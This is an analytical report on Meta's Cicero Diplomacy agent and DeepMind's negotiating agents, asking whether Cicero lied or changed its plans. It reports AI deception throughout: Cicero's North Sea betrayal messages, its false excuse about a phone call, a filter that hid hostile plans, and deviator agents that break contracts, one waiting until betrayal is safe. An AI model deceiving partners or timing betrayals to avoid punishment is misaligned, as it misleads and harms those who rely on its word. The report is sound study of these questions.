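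Past conversation affected the decision in two other ways. The planner compared only 35 candidate actions per player, the ones τ rated most likely from a pool of 60, so an action that clashed badly with the conversation might never be compared. Agreements also changed u(a) itself. If England seemed likely to support the move to Sweden, that move was worth more to Germany. Neither effect bound Germany to keep its word to England. A member of the development team, answering questions online in December 2022 through the account MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero "always tries to maximize its own score", apart from the penalty for playing unlike a human. When every action was worth the same, as in a hopeless position, that penalty determined the choice, and Cicero might retaliate against its attackers as a person would.

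### Two filters with different aims

One filter, for intent correspondence, was meant to catch messages that strayed from Cicero's plan. It used the conversation to estimate the probability of Cicero's planned action, first without the new message and then with it, and blocked the message if it lowered that probability by more than 0.005. For example, if Cicero planned to move to Sweden, the message "I need my fleet in Denmark" would make the move look much less likely, so the filter would block it.

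Brown and colleagues calibrated this filter on 1,013 messages from games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Experts found that 20 messages contradicted their intents. The filter blocked 13 of these (65 percent) and about 240 of the others (24 percent), so only about one blocked message in 20 was a contradiction. Filtering reduced the share of contradictions from 2 percent of all messages to about 0.9 percent of those that passed. An expert then reviewed the filter's results in five more games, which Cicero played against itself. The expert agreed that most of the blocked messages were not clear contradictions, but thought the conversation was better without them, as many were "generic waffle". In the league, this filter blocked 18.78 percent of generated messages.

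The value filter was meant to keep Cicero from warning its victims by telling them its true plan. Brown and colleagues compare such a warning to announcing "rock" before a round of rock-paper-scissors. For each of eight candidate messages, Cicero predicted how the recipient would act after reading it, then calculated the expected score of its own planned action against that response. If the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the filter removed the bottom three, and Cicero picked at random from the rest. Brown and colleagues set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15 percent of the time.

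If Cicero intends to take Belgium from France, the message "I'm coming for Belgium" matches its plan and would pass the correspondence filter. But the message would probably lead France to defend Belgium, so it would rank low and the value filter might remove it. A message about Italy would survive. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this filtering as a way to conceal hostile plans. The value filter didn't look for false statements that would help Cicero, so only the correspondence filter could stop them.

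In a test on 127 situations, when experts had a preference, they chose the messages that the value filter kept over those it removed 62 percent of the time. This margin is modest and reflects the experts' opinions of the messages, not the results of games. Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on the project, doubted that such leaks did much harm. Without giving figures, he told Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that performance was better even when Cicero openly said it was attacking, because players then believed it when it said it would not attack.

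### How well messages matched the plan

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, as saying that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". Brown and colleagues tested how close the language model came to this before any filtering. Two expert players rated its messages in 126 situations, along with messages from two simpler models, one that saw only the conversation and one that also saw the state of the game.

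| Model | Consistent with the plan | Consistent with the game | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 76.19% | 61.90% | 20.64% |
| Conversation and game | 83.33% | 84.13% | 29.37% |
| Conversation, game and intents (Cicero) | 92.86% | 87.30% | 37.30% |

Giving the model the intents cut the number of messages that contradicted the plan from 21 to 9 out of 126. The simpler models did well considering that they couldn't see the plan, probably because many messages in Diplomacy are too vague to contradict anything. The experts who rated the messages were members of the research team and had chosen situations they found interesting, but they didn't know which model had written each message. The sample is also small, and the ratings don't measure whether Cicero later kept to the plan.

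In the league, Cicero played 40 games between August 19 and October 13, 2022, against 82 people who had not been told that a program was in their game. It sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

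These results show that a program could play very well while describing its real plans in most of its messages. It is harder to say how much the link between plan and message contributed, because nobody tested a version of Cicero without that link against people. The team explained through MetaAI_Official that such a version would probably have frustrated the other players and revealed that it was a machine.

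Simulated games did not show a benefit from the link. Against six programs that imitated human play, Cicero averaged 32.0 percent, compared with 35.5 percent when the intents were removed and all filters were off. Against six copies of Cicero, the version without intents scored 14.5 percent, about the same as the 14.3 percent expected if all seven players were equal. Brown and colleagues don't conclude that misreporting one's plans is harmless. Their imitation programs responded to the number of friendly messages and hardly at all to the content, and a program without filters could send more of them. Partners that can't detect broken agreements can't punish them, so these games were a poor test of whether sincerity improves results.

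### What happened when the plan changed

Suppose that Cicero, playing Germany, has told England that it will move to Sweden, and a message from France then makes Denmark look better. The planner compares the two moves by the rule above and may switch. It doesn't consult a list of earlier statements, check what England has arranged, or estimate what England will lose. The promise remains only in the conversation text given to the models. Brown and colleagues cut that input to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so promises from much earlier in a game could drop out altogether.

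Cicero's design did more to keep new messages consistent with its current plan than to correct earlier ones. If Cicero wrote to England again, its language model would base the message on the new plan, and the correspondence filter would tend to block a renewed promise of Sweden. But Cicero didn't have to write again. The model that determined whether to contact a player received the conversation and the board as input but not the intents, so a change of plan could not prompt a message. Brown and colleagues added a rule that made Cicero try to contact a player when its initial plan for the turn involved cooperating with that player, but no corresponding rule for plans it had dropped.

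Even if Cicero drafted a correction, it might not have been sent. If Germany's new plan harmed England, a warning would help England defend itself and lower the value of Germany's move, so the value filter could remove the warning. A correction about a harmless change would more easily get through, so a partner could not take Cicero's silence as reassurance. MetaAI_Official acknowledged that Cicero didn't always follow through on what it had discussed, since its plan might change.

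Brown and colleagues write that Cicero also reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, without modeling how it would affect trust and relationships over a game. Adam Lerer, another developer, said that the program "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying", and gave this as one reason the team had abandoned deception. The same weakness affected sincere promises that Cicero later dropped. The function that valued future positions used the board and recent moves as input, but not messages. If Cicero attacked England, the resulting position had the same value whether or not Cicero had just promised peace.

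## Did Cicero lie, or did it change its mind?

Cicero kept no list of its promises and had no rule for announcing a change of plan, so it was bound to break some agreements without warning. Its developers and its critics disagree about what it was planning when it made those agreements.

### What the developers claimed

Brown and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis was more exact in a post quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, writing that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", but that "sometimes it changes its mind". Andrew Goff, answering questions through MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero only "lied" by accident. He said that "you could see when it sent messages it meant them", and that its plan changed later.

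Cicero's design largely supports the view that it changed its mind, because the language model wrote its messages from orders the planner had already chosen. No part of the program searched for false statements about Cicero's moves that would help it win. Brown and colleagues kept this design even though honest messages could give away Cicero's attacks.

The claims have limits, though. "Largely" allows for exceptions, and Lewis was writing only about the moves Cicero was planning. Goff had seen the program's workings during games but gave no count of how often its messages matched its plan.

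### What the critics claimed

*AI Deception*, by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, examines the game logs that Meta released and concludes that the claims of honesty were false. It says that a commitment is honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then upholds it. These conditions correspond to the tests of sincerity and keeping used here, and the paper accuses Cicero of failing both.

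Park and colleagues define deception as regularly causing others to believe false things in pursuit of some goal other than telling the truth. A program can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals of its own. They chose it because they care about the risk to people, which depends on how a system behaves. Their definition of deception is broader than this report's definition of a lie.

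### The North Sea messages

The main example in *AI Deception* comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. A summary by two of the paper's authors gives the messages in order. Cicero first proposed to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, which England held. Germany agreed to invade.

Cicero then wrote to England, offered an alliance and promised to "support the North Sea". In the game, this means ordering a French unit to help the English fleet there hold out against two attacking units. After England accepted, Cicero wrote to Germany again: "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

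Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero made the alliance with England only after planning with Germany to betray England. The last message is the strongest evidence against Cicero, because in it Cicero gives England's mistaken trust as a reason to attack. If a person had sent these three messages, few people would believe they were all sincere.

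But Cicero recomputed its plan every time it sent or received a message. Its promise to England could have been sincere if the plan changed twice, first to supporting England after Germany had agreed to attack, and then to dropping that support after England had accepted it. England's acceptance could explain the second change, because Cicero might have expected England to rely on French support and defend itself less, which would make an attack more attractive. The first change is harder to explain, because Germany's agreement to invade gave France no obvious reason to start defending the North Sea.

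The remark about what England thinks is consistent with both a lie and a change of mind. If France had really held the plan and then dropped it, England could still have believed in it, and the remark would be true. The remark may also be weak evidence about Cicero's planning, because the planner controlled only which moves a message was based on. The language model had learned the rest from human players, who do write such things after a successful trick.

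A third possibility is that the promise to England was garbled and never matched the plan. In the calibration test described earlier, about 0.9 percent of the messages that passed the filter contradicted Cicero's plan. At that rate, nearly 50 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the league would have done so, and anyone searching the logs for false promises would be likely to find a few. Two changes of plan in a row could be about as rare. If each had a 10 percent chance, both would happen 1 percent of the time.

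The episode is deceptive under Park and colleagues' definition whichever of these explanations is right, as long as it was part of a pattern. But they also write that Cicero made a commitment "it never intended to keep". That is a claim about Cicero's plan when it wrote to England, and the order of the messages can't prove it.

### Which intents would settle it

The intents behind the last two messages would rule out some of the explanations.

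| Explanation | French order planned when Cicero wrote to England | French order planned when it wrote to Germany again |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero changed its mind | Support the English fleet | Something else |
| Cicero lied to England | Something else, such as supporting the German attack | Something else |
| The promise was garbled | Something else | Something else |
| Cicero misled Germany instead | Support the English fleet | Support the English fleet |

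If Cicero was planning to support the English fleet when it made the promise, Park and colleagues are wrong about this case. If it wasn't, Goff is wrong that Cicero meant the message, but we still can't tell from the intents whether the message was a lie or a garbled promise. To tell, we would need the other messages Cicero considered sending and their scores in the value filter.

If the value filter removed honest candidates because they would have led England to defend itself, but left the false promise, then the promise was sent partly because of its effect on England. That would come close to a lie, even though no part of the program had the goal of writing a false message. But Brown and colleagues set the filter to act only about 15 percent of the time, and if it didn't act here, the false promise was an accident.

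Researchers could rerun part of the episode. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, Meta released the code, the trained models and the logs of Cicero's games, but the logs include only conversations with players who consented. The log of this game cited in *AI Deception* contains only France's conversations with England, Germany and Russia, so a rerun would lack anything France discussed with the other three players. The planner also relies on random sampling, so a rerun would show which intents were likely, but not which ones Cicero had.

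### Broken truces and an invented girlfriend

The other broken agreements in *AI Deception* fit the developers' account better. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, which both would keep their units out of, and then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. A single change of mind would explain this, since the promise came before the hostile plan. Park and colleagues class this case as betrayal, not premeditated deception.

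In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then turn on Austria. This could be true, because the planner did predict what Russia would do. But the planner didn't control Cicero's explanations, so this one is poor evidence of why it attacked.

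Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's lead developers, made a third case public. Meta's systems went down for ten minutes while Cicero was playing France. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The statement was false when Cicero sent it and wasn't about a plan, so a change of plan can't explain it.

Neither of the filters was designed to catch this excuse, because it didn't contradict any planned move and would barely have affected how the other player moved. It falls outside Lewis's claim, which covers only planned actions, but it counts against describing Cicero as honest in general. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. There is no sign that the program chose it for that purpose. A model trained on human messages would produce human excuses anyway.

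The developers had a clearer purpose. Brown and colleagues waited until the research ended to reveal that a program had been playing in the league, and a truthful answer about the outage would have exposed the experiment. Whether or not the excuse itself was a lie, the false belief that Cicero was a person came from its developers' decision to conceal the program.

### How often Cicero broke its word

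A few examples from 40 games can't show how common broken promises were. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this in 24 new games. People filled 69 of the 168 seats, with some playing more than once, and Cicero filled the other 99. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game and told them beforehand that they would face a program. Games typically lasted 14 movement turns of ten minutes each. Cicero won 20 of the 24.

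Their formula for a broken commitment is

BC(a, A) = 1 if a ∉ A, and 0 otherwise,

where a is an action the sender told the recipient it would take, and A is the set of orders the sender finally gave. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden and that move isn't among its orders, BC is 1. The formula takes no account of what Germany was planning when it agreed, so it tests whether a statement was kept, but not whether it was sincere.

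To apply the formula to thousands of messages, the researchers trained a program to translate English into structured descriptions of moves. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) gives the example of Germany promising to support an English invasion of Sweden. The researchers would then check whether Germany gave that support.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate |
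|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, people broke their word to each other about twice as often per message as Cicero broke its word to them. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, which is hard to reconcile with *AI Deception* describing Cicero as "an expert liar".

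But Cicero also sent more messages, about 205 per seat compared with about 107 for people. The detector found almost as many broken commitments per seat for Cicero (1.3) as for people (1.4). Cicero's low rate per message may partly reflect a large number of messages that made no commitment.

The detector also made many mistakes. Only about half of the messages it flagged were really broken commitments (precision 0.51), and it missed about three in ten of the real ones (recall 0.71). If these figures apply equally to Cicero and to people, the 53 flagged messages from Cicero to people represent about 38 real breaches, or 0.55 percent, and the rate between people falls to 1.1 percent, still twice as high. But if two-thirds of the flags on Cicero's messages were correct and only one-third of those on human messages, the two rates would be the same.

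The detector can't catch a broken promise that didn't name a specific move. In one game, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to a human playing Italy. Italy replied "Of course!" and offered to work together against Austria, but was deceiving Turkey. Because Italy hadn't promised a particular order, the detector had nothing to compare with its moves. The detector also looked back only one message, so it missed agreements reached over several messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero's talk was more transactional than that of top human players, who rely more on building alliances. If that is right, the detector probably missed more broken promises by people than by Cicero.

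The detector missed many of the lies that players reported. People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, while the detector found 98 broken commitments in human messages. The marked messages also included hedging about alliances and lies about other players. Cicero couldn't mark its own messages, so there is no matching figure for it.

Wongkamjan and colleagues logged 2,632 of Cicero's intents, but used them to measure persuasion. They treated these intents as Cicero's plans before negotiation, so the intents can't show what Cicero was planning when it sent a later message. Sorting the 53 flagged messages into changed plans, false statements and detector errors would require knowing what Cicero intended when it sent each one.

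### Why people suspected Cicero more

The detector found fewer broken commitments in Cicero's messages than in people's, but people suspected Cicero of lying more often. They marked 14.4 percent of the messages they received from Cicero as lies (1,005 messages), compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. The detector found 53 broken commitments in Cicero's messages.

These suspicions are weak evidence that Cicero was lying. People marked 45 of their messages to each other as lies, and the recipients caught only five. People also knew that a program was playing and became good at recognizing it. By the end of a game, their guesses about which players were Cicero had an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Some may simply have distrusted the program. Others may have noticed that it had changed its plan without telling them, which would have looked like a lie.

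Cicero was also less persuasive than human players. When it suggested a move to a person who had planned something else, that person adopted it 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent when the suggestion came from another person. Distrust could explain part of this gap, but the study didn't test this.

### Did talking help Cicero win?

Park and colleagues write that repeated deception helped Cicero win game 438141, in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries, but only three of the copies in each game could send messages. The results suggest that Cicero's tactics mattered far more than anything it said.

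The three talking copies used ordinary English in 60 of the games. In another 60, the system passed on only messages about game actions. In the rest, it sent random messages from old games, which looked like negotiation but were unlikely to fit the position on the board.

Messages limited to game actions helped most. They gained a copy of Cicero 0.2 more supply centers than random messages did, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect could easily be zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. If sensible messages helped Cicero no more than random ones, false messages are unlikely to have been the source of its strength.

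This only shows how copies of Cicero respond to each other. A person might react more strongly to an offer of friendship, so the promise to England could still have helped France in that one game.

### Is it enough to mean it at the time?

Suppose every promise Cicero broke had matched its plan at the time. This would still be a weak defense if the plan could change after every message. In Bratman's account, intentions should be stable, and an agent needs a special reason to give one up. Cicero's intent was only the best move it had found so far. Such a program could promise the same fleet to England, then to Russia, then to Italy, and pass a sincerity test each time by replanning in between. At least two of the three countries would be no better off than if it had lied.

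A sincere promise can create a reason to break it. Suppose that Cicero, playing France, plans to stay out of the English Channel and offers England a truce there. England agrees, so Cicero now expects the English fleet to leave. An empty Channel is easier to take, so Cicero may then plan to take it. Each message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, but England is left as exposed as if Cicero had lied. Cicero's design did nothing to prevent this, because it chose its intents without accounting for future replies. It offered the truce without checking whether it would still want one after England agreed.

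The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a similar point in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, calling honesty "a system-level property, not a part-level property". Gwern suspected that training had taught Cicero to favor statements that led to profitable betrayals later. Cicero's training games against itself contained no dialogue, which makes this less likely. But the Channel example shows that honest parts can produce a betrayal even without such training.

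In Cicero's defense, it could change its plan after every message but may have done so rarely. The detector flagged 53 broken commitments among 6,960 messages to people. Even if only one message in ten contained a definite commitment, Cicero would have broken fewer than 8 percent of them by the detector's count. A plan that usually lasts until the deadline is stable enough for a partner to use, whether or not it counts philosophically as an intention. The detector's gaps make this figure uncertain, but it is far from what we would expect if Cicero's plans meant nothing.

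*AI Deception* goes too far in the other direction by requiring a speaker to also uphold a commitment. If Germany sincerely promises England that it will move to Sweden, then sees a threat to Denmark and immediately tells England it can't go, Germany fails that standard. England may be annoyed and deserve compensation, but Germany hasn't deceived it.

A fairer standard would let a speaker change its plan as long as it warns anyone relying on the old one. Cicero does badly by this standard, even if all its promises were sincere. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes how Cicero could state its intent, change it seconds later and continue the conversation without mentioning the change.

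We can also judge the North Sea messages by this standard without the missing intents. Whether Cicero had changed its mind, lied or sent a garbled promise, England was counting on support that Cicero was not planning to give, and Cicero pointed this out to Germany rather than England.

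## What does breaking agreements gain, and how can other agents defend themselves?

We can't tell from Cicero's games how much it gained by breaking agreements, because it differed from its opponents in many other ways. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind published a cleaner comparison in December 2022, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. They built programs that all negotiated in the same way and differed only in how they treated an agreement afterwards.

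### Contracts between programs

These programs don't use English. They agree on contracts, each covering only the coming turn. If A_i and A_j are the sets of legal actions open to players i and j, a contract is a pair of restricted sets,

D = (R_i, R_j), with R_i ⊆ A_i and R_j ⊆ A_j.

An action here is a full set of orders for a player's units, and a player violates the contract by choosing an action outside its restricted set. In one of Kramár and colleagues' examples, the Red player may not move from the Ruhr to Burgundy and must move from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony. Both may order their other units as they like. A contract can also fix every order by leaving only one action in each player's set. Both kinds of contract are unambiguous, and checking whether a player kept one is trivial.

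The programs reached contracts under two sets of rules. In the Mutual Proposal protocol, players can agree only to a one-turn peace, during which neither may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply center the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The peace takes effect only if both propose it, and a player may be at peace with several others at once.

In the Propose-Choose protocol, each player may offer every other player one contract that fixes every order for both players. Each player then picks one contract from those it has offered or received, and two players have a deal only if they pick the same one. Germany could have 12 contracts to choose from but close only one. If its offer to England mostly benefits Germany, England will probably pick someone else's offer.

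### Choosing a deal

Each program has two neural networks, taken from an earlier DeepMind agent that played without talking. One generates likely actions, and the other estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. To value a contract, the program simulates the next turn many times, drawing the two parties' actions only from those the contract allows, and averages the resulting chances of winning. It proposes a peace contract if its own average chance is higher in simulations with the contract than without it.

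Propose-Choose allows far too many contracts to check, so the program samples promising actions for each side and combines them into candidate deals. It ranks these by the Nash bargaining solution, which favors the deal with the largest value of

(d_i − d_i⁰) × (d_j − d_j⁰).

Here d_i is player i's chance of winning with the deal and d_i⁰ is its chance without it. A deal qualifies only if it leaves both sides better off. In the table's invented example, Germany has a 12 percent chance of winning with no deals and England has a 14 percent chance.

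| Deal | Germany's chance | England's chance | Score if England has no other offer | Score if France could offer England 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15% | 8 × 1 = 8 | Excluded |
| B | 16% | 18% | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| C | 14% | 20% | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

Germany prefers deal A, but the program proposes B, or C if England has a good alternative. To find such alternatives, the program simulates bargaining among all seven players and adjusts each side's no-deal value before making any offers.

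Kramár and colleagues first tested "Baseline Negotiators", agents whose contracts were binding. They mixed them with silent agents that chose their moves in the same way, and ran 10,000 games for each mix. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 56 percent more often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators. With six negotiators and one silent agent, a ratio of 2.49 means that each negotiator wins about 15.6 percent of games and the silent agent 6.3 percent, if every game has one winner. Seven equal players would win 14.3 percent each, so the ratio mostly reflects how badly the silent agent does, since the negotiators still compete with one another.

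### Two ways to break a contract

When contracts are no longer binding, an agent can agree to one and then break it. The Simple Deviator negotiates exactly like a Baseline Negotiator but then chooses its action as if it had no contract, so it doesn't assume its partner will keep the contract either.

The Conditional Deviator does count on its partner. It simulates the turn on the assumption that the partner will comply, then compares the best action it can find, c\*, with the best action that respects all its contracts, c′. It breaks its word if

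φ = Q(c\*) − Q(c′) > 0,

where Q is its estimated chance of winning. If keeping the contract gives it a 20 percent chance and breaking it gives 20.1 percent, it breaks it.

Kramár and colleagues found that, even with rules this simple, the Simple Deviator did significantly better than agents that never broke a contract, and the Conditional Deviator won two to nearly three times as often as they did. In a game with one deviator and six honest negotiators, a ratio of three would give the deviator a third of all wins and each of the others a ninth.

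A contract lets each side predict what the other will do and holds the other to it. A deviator gets both benefits without accepting the restriction itself. Agents that cooperate without a defense against this are vulnerable even when they cooperate well. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which uses a variant of the game designed to measure cooperation, reports that most of its agents achieved high welfare by disarming together but were "highly exploitable".

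### Were the deviators insincere?

A Simple Deviator would ignore a contract even if it had to act the moment it agreed. Its agreement therefore matches its current plan, and is sincere, only when the contract allows the move it already prefers. The agreement is still not a lie, because the agent's program makes no use of the partner's false belief. In Bergstra and Burgess's terms, it comes closest to an indifferent announcement.

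The Conditional Deviator is harder to classify. When it decides which contract to offer, it assumes in its simulations that both sides will comply. It looks for a profitable breach only after the deal has closed. A researcher who logged its calculations would see a plan to comply followed by a change of plan, just as in honest replanning, even though the only intervening event was the partner's acceptance. If the deal makes a breach profitable, the deviator's rule guarantees that it will break the deal, so its agreement was insincere even though no earlier calculation contains the breach. An agent that was certain to betray its partner could therefore appear honest in a log of intents like Cicero's.

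The Conditional Deviator also doesn't lie in the strict sense. It exploits its partner's belief once the partner has formed it, but it doesn't choose its offers in order to do so. An agent that searched for contracts worth breaking would presumably do even more damage.

### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues gave the honest negotiators two possible defenses. Both kinds of defender behave like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them, and they never break contracts themselves. A Binary Negotiator responds to a breach by refusing all further deals with that partner for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent also sets out to harm it. Instead of maximizing its own chance of winning, V_i, it maximizes

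V_i − αV_j,

where V_j is the deviator's chance of winning and α sets how much the agent cares about lowering it. At α = 0 it ignores the breach. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1, so that costing the deviator one percentage point is worth as much to the agent as gaining one. If several partners have broken contracts with it, it subtracts all their chances.

Suppose Germany has broken a contract with England, and England can now choose between two moves. The first gives England a 20 percent chance of winning and Germany 18 percent, while the second gives England 17 percent and Germany 10 percent. An ordinary negotiator picks the first. A Sanctioning Agent subtracts Germany's chance from its own, which scores the first move at 2 and the second at 7, so it picks the second. This lowers its own chance of winning by three percentage points and Germany's by eight.

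| Who the Conditional Deviators played against | Result |
|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiators | Deviators won two or three times as often |
| Binary Negotiators | Deviators could still lead when there were few Binary Negotiators, but by much less; in other mixes they fell behind |
| Sanctioning Agents | Deviators won much less often when Sanctioning Agents outnumbered them |

In a seven-player game, it takes at least four Sanctioning Agents to outnumber the deviators. Their number matters because each one punishes only breaches of its own contracts. A deviator makes an enemy of each Sanctioning Agent it betrays, so one that betrays every partner it can may soon have six enemies. Each game contained only two kinds of agent, so the results don't show how a few Sanctioning Agents would fare if the deviators could also keep exploiting trusting negotiators.

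### A deviator that waits

Both deviators were easy to punish because they broke contracts early and for tiny gains. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until a breach looks both profitable and safe. From then on it plays as a Conditional Deviator.

It measures profit by φ, the immediate gain from a breach. It measures danger by

ψ = min(V_p, 1 − V_d − V_p),

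where V_d is the deviator's own chance of winning after the breach and V_p is that of its strongest contract partner. The last term is the combined chance of everyone else. It strikes when φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another. These invented positions show what ψ picks out.

| Position after the breach | Deviator | Strongest partner | Everyone else | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner is too weak to retaliate | 55% | 10% | 35% | 10% |
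| The partner dominates the board | 30% | 62% | 8% | 8% |
| The sides are evenly matched | 30% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Betraying a dominant partner may be less risky than it seems. If England and Germany are the only serious contenders left, England already has every reason to attack Germany, and Germany adds little to that by breaking a contract.

The researchers tried a range of thresholds, playing over 40,000 games for each with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. Under Mutual Proposal, the best deviator kept 99.8 percent of its contracts and won 1.7 percent more often than the Sanctioning Agents. Under Propose-Choose, the best kept 99.7 percent and won 1.0 percent more often. A 1.7 percent advantage is about 145 wins in a thousand games, against 142 or 143 for each opponent. Over 40,000 games, a player no better than its opponents would get a lead that large by chance about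 one time in eight. Picking the best of many settings also favors lucky results, so the true advantage may be smaller.

When the Learned Deviator did break a contract, it did so late, on average in turn 82 under Mutual Proposal, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53.1 percent of those games. The breaches don't fully explain that win rate, because the deviator waited for positions in which it would gain from a breach and its partners could do little about it.

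Most of the time, the threat of sanctions made an agent with no commitment to honesty behave like an honest one. But a partner should not treat 99.8 percent as the chance that the agent will keep its next contract, because the agent kept its agreements during the long period when breaking them was dangerous and broke them when doing so could decide the game. Kramár and colleagues note that human players do the same. England should trust such a partner less as the end of the game approaches, whatever its record, because there is less time left to punish it.

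### Why sanctions may not last

In the example above, England's sanction lowered its own chance of winning by 3 percentage points and Germany's by 8. Since the seven players' chances add up to 100 percent, the other five gained 11 points between them without doing anything. Punishing a deviator therefore helps the uninvolved players and hurts the agent that was betrayed.

An agent that learns from its results therefore has a reason to stop sanctioning. It might keep its protection if it did, because the Learned Deviator considers how strong its partners are but not whether a particular partner would retaliate. The deviator's thresholds reflect the population it was tuned against. If one of the six Sanctioning Agents stopped sanctioning, the deviator would be as cautious with it as before, so that agent would benefit from a threat that only the others would carry out. If enough agents stopped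 for this reason, breaking contracts would become advantageous again.

Sanctioning Agents may also learn to break contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues examined both temptations and concluded that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only near an equilibrium, whereas simple repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma can have a fully stable cooperative equilibrium. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) warn in DeepMind's summary of the work, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, that these pressures can gradually erode cooperation, and suggest playing repeatedly against the same opponents or adding a reputation system. Either would also help with the late breach, because the agents' relationship would continue after the last turn of a game.

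### What should a sanction respond to?

The Sanctioning Agents check only whether the contract allowed the partner's action. That was fair in this study because players moved right after closing their deals, so they had no time to learn anything that might give them an honest reason to change their minds. In a game with ordinary talks, the same rule would also punish Germany if it sincerely promised Sweden, then broke the promise after seeing the threat to Denmark.

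The punishment is severe as well, since it lasts for the rest of the game. Suppose Germany makes one sincere agreement with England each turn and has a 5 percent chance of failing to keep it. Over 14 turns, it has a 51 percent chance of failing at least once and making a permanent enemy of England. If England waited for a second failure, the risk would fall to 15 percent. But that would let every deviator break one agreement unpunished, and the Learned Deviator needs to break only one. England could limit the damage by forgiving a first breach only early in the game, while it still has time to punish a repeat.

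Punishing insincerity instead of broken contracts would spare agents that honestly changed their plans, but England can't see what Germany was planning. Researchers face a similar difficulty. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how language-model agents handle conflicting demands, defines deception by behavior rather than intent, as Park and colleagues did for Cicero. Punishing every broken contract also discourages careless promises and prevents agents from escaping punishment with invented excuses, but agents may promise less than they could safely deliver.

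But England can see whether Germany warned it in time. Suppose Germany would gain 8 by switching to Denmark and lose 12 if sanctioned, while England would lose only 1 if warned immediately.

| What Germany does | Every breach brings a sanction | Only a silent breach does, and Germany makes good the loss after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its word | 0 | 0 |
| Warns England and switches | 8 − 12 = −4 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
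| Switches silently | 8 − 12 = −4 | 8 − 12 = −4 |

Under the stricter rule, Germany sticks to a plan that both sides could gain by dropping. If Germany gained 15 from switching instead of 8, it would switch anyway and have no reason to warn England, since the sanction would be the same either way. If England instead sanctions Germany for failing to warn it, Germany has a reason to do so. This also deters a surprise attack on Norway, because Germany would either ruin the attack by warning England or be sanctioned for staying silent. In effect, the sanction is a penalty for leaving an agreement, like those Sandholm and Lesser would have the parties fix in advance, except that the injured party enforces it instead of a court.

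The rule needs a deadline, or Germany could send its warning when England can no longer change its orders. It also needs to recognize when an agent has been released from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* argues that the power to release an agent should depend on standing, meaning one's position in relation to that promise, and not on rank. Even if France were the strongest player on the board, it couldn't release Germany from a promise made to England.

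### Recognizing a false offer before accepting it

Sanctions come after the damage, so it also helps to detect false offers while a defender can still refuse them. The games with Cicero showed that people are poor at this. Programs may need help even more, because people may lie to them more often. In those games, Wongkamjan and colleagues counted 273 deliberate lies by people to Cicero and 45 to other people, or about 5.3 percent and 2.0 percent of the messages each received.

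Researchers who want to train a detector need messages they know to be true or false. *It Takes Two to Lie*, published by Denis Peskov and colleagues in 2020, provides 17,289 private messages from 12 games between people. Senders marked 842 of their messages as lies, and recipients marked the ones they thought were lies. Unlike final orders, the senders' marks directly record whether each message was sincere.

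A keyword sort classed 286 of the 842 lies as deceptive moves, such as false promises of support. Many of the others had nothing to do with moves, as when players feigned friendship or withheld information. One player apologized for having entered some orders and forgotten to change them, then marked the apology as a lie, so an agent that forgave every breach with a plausible excuse would have forgiven that one.

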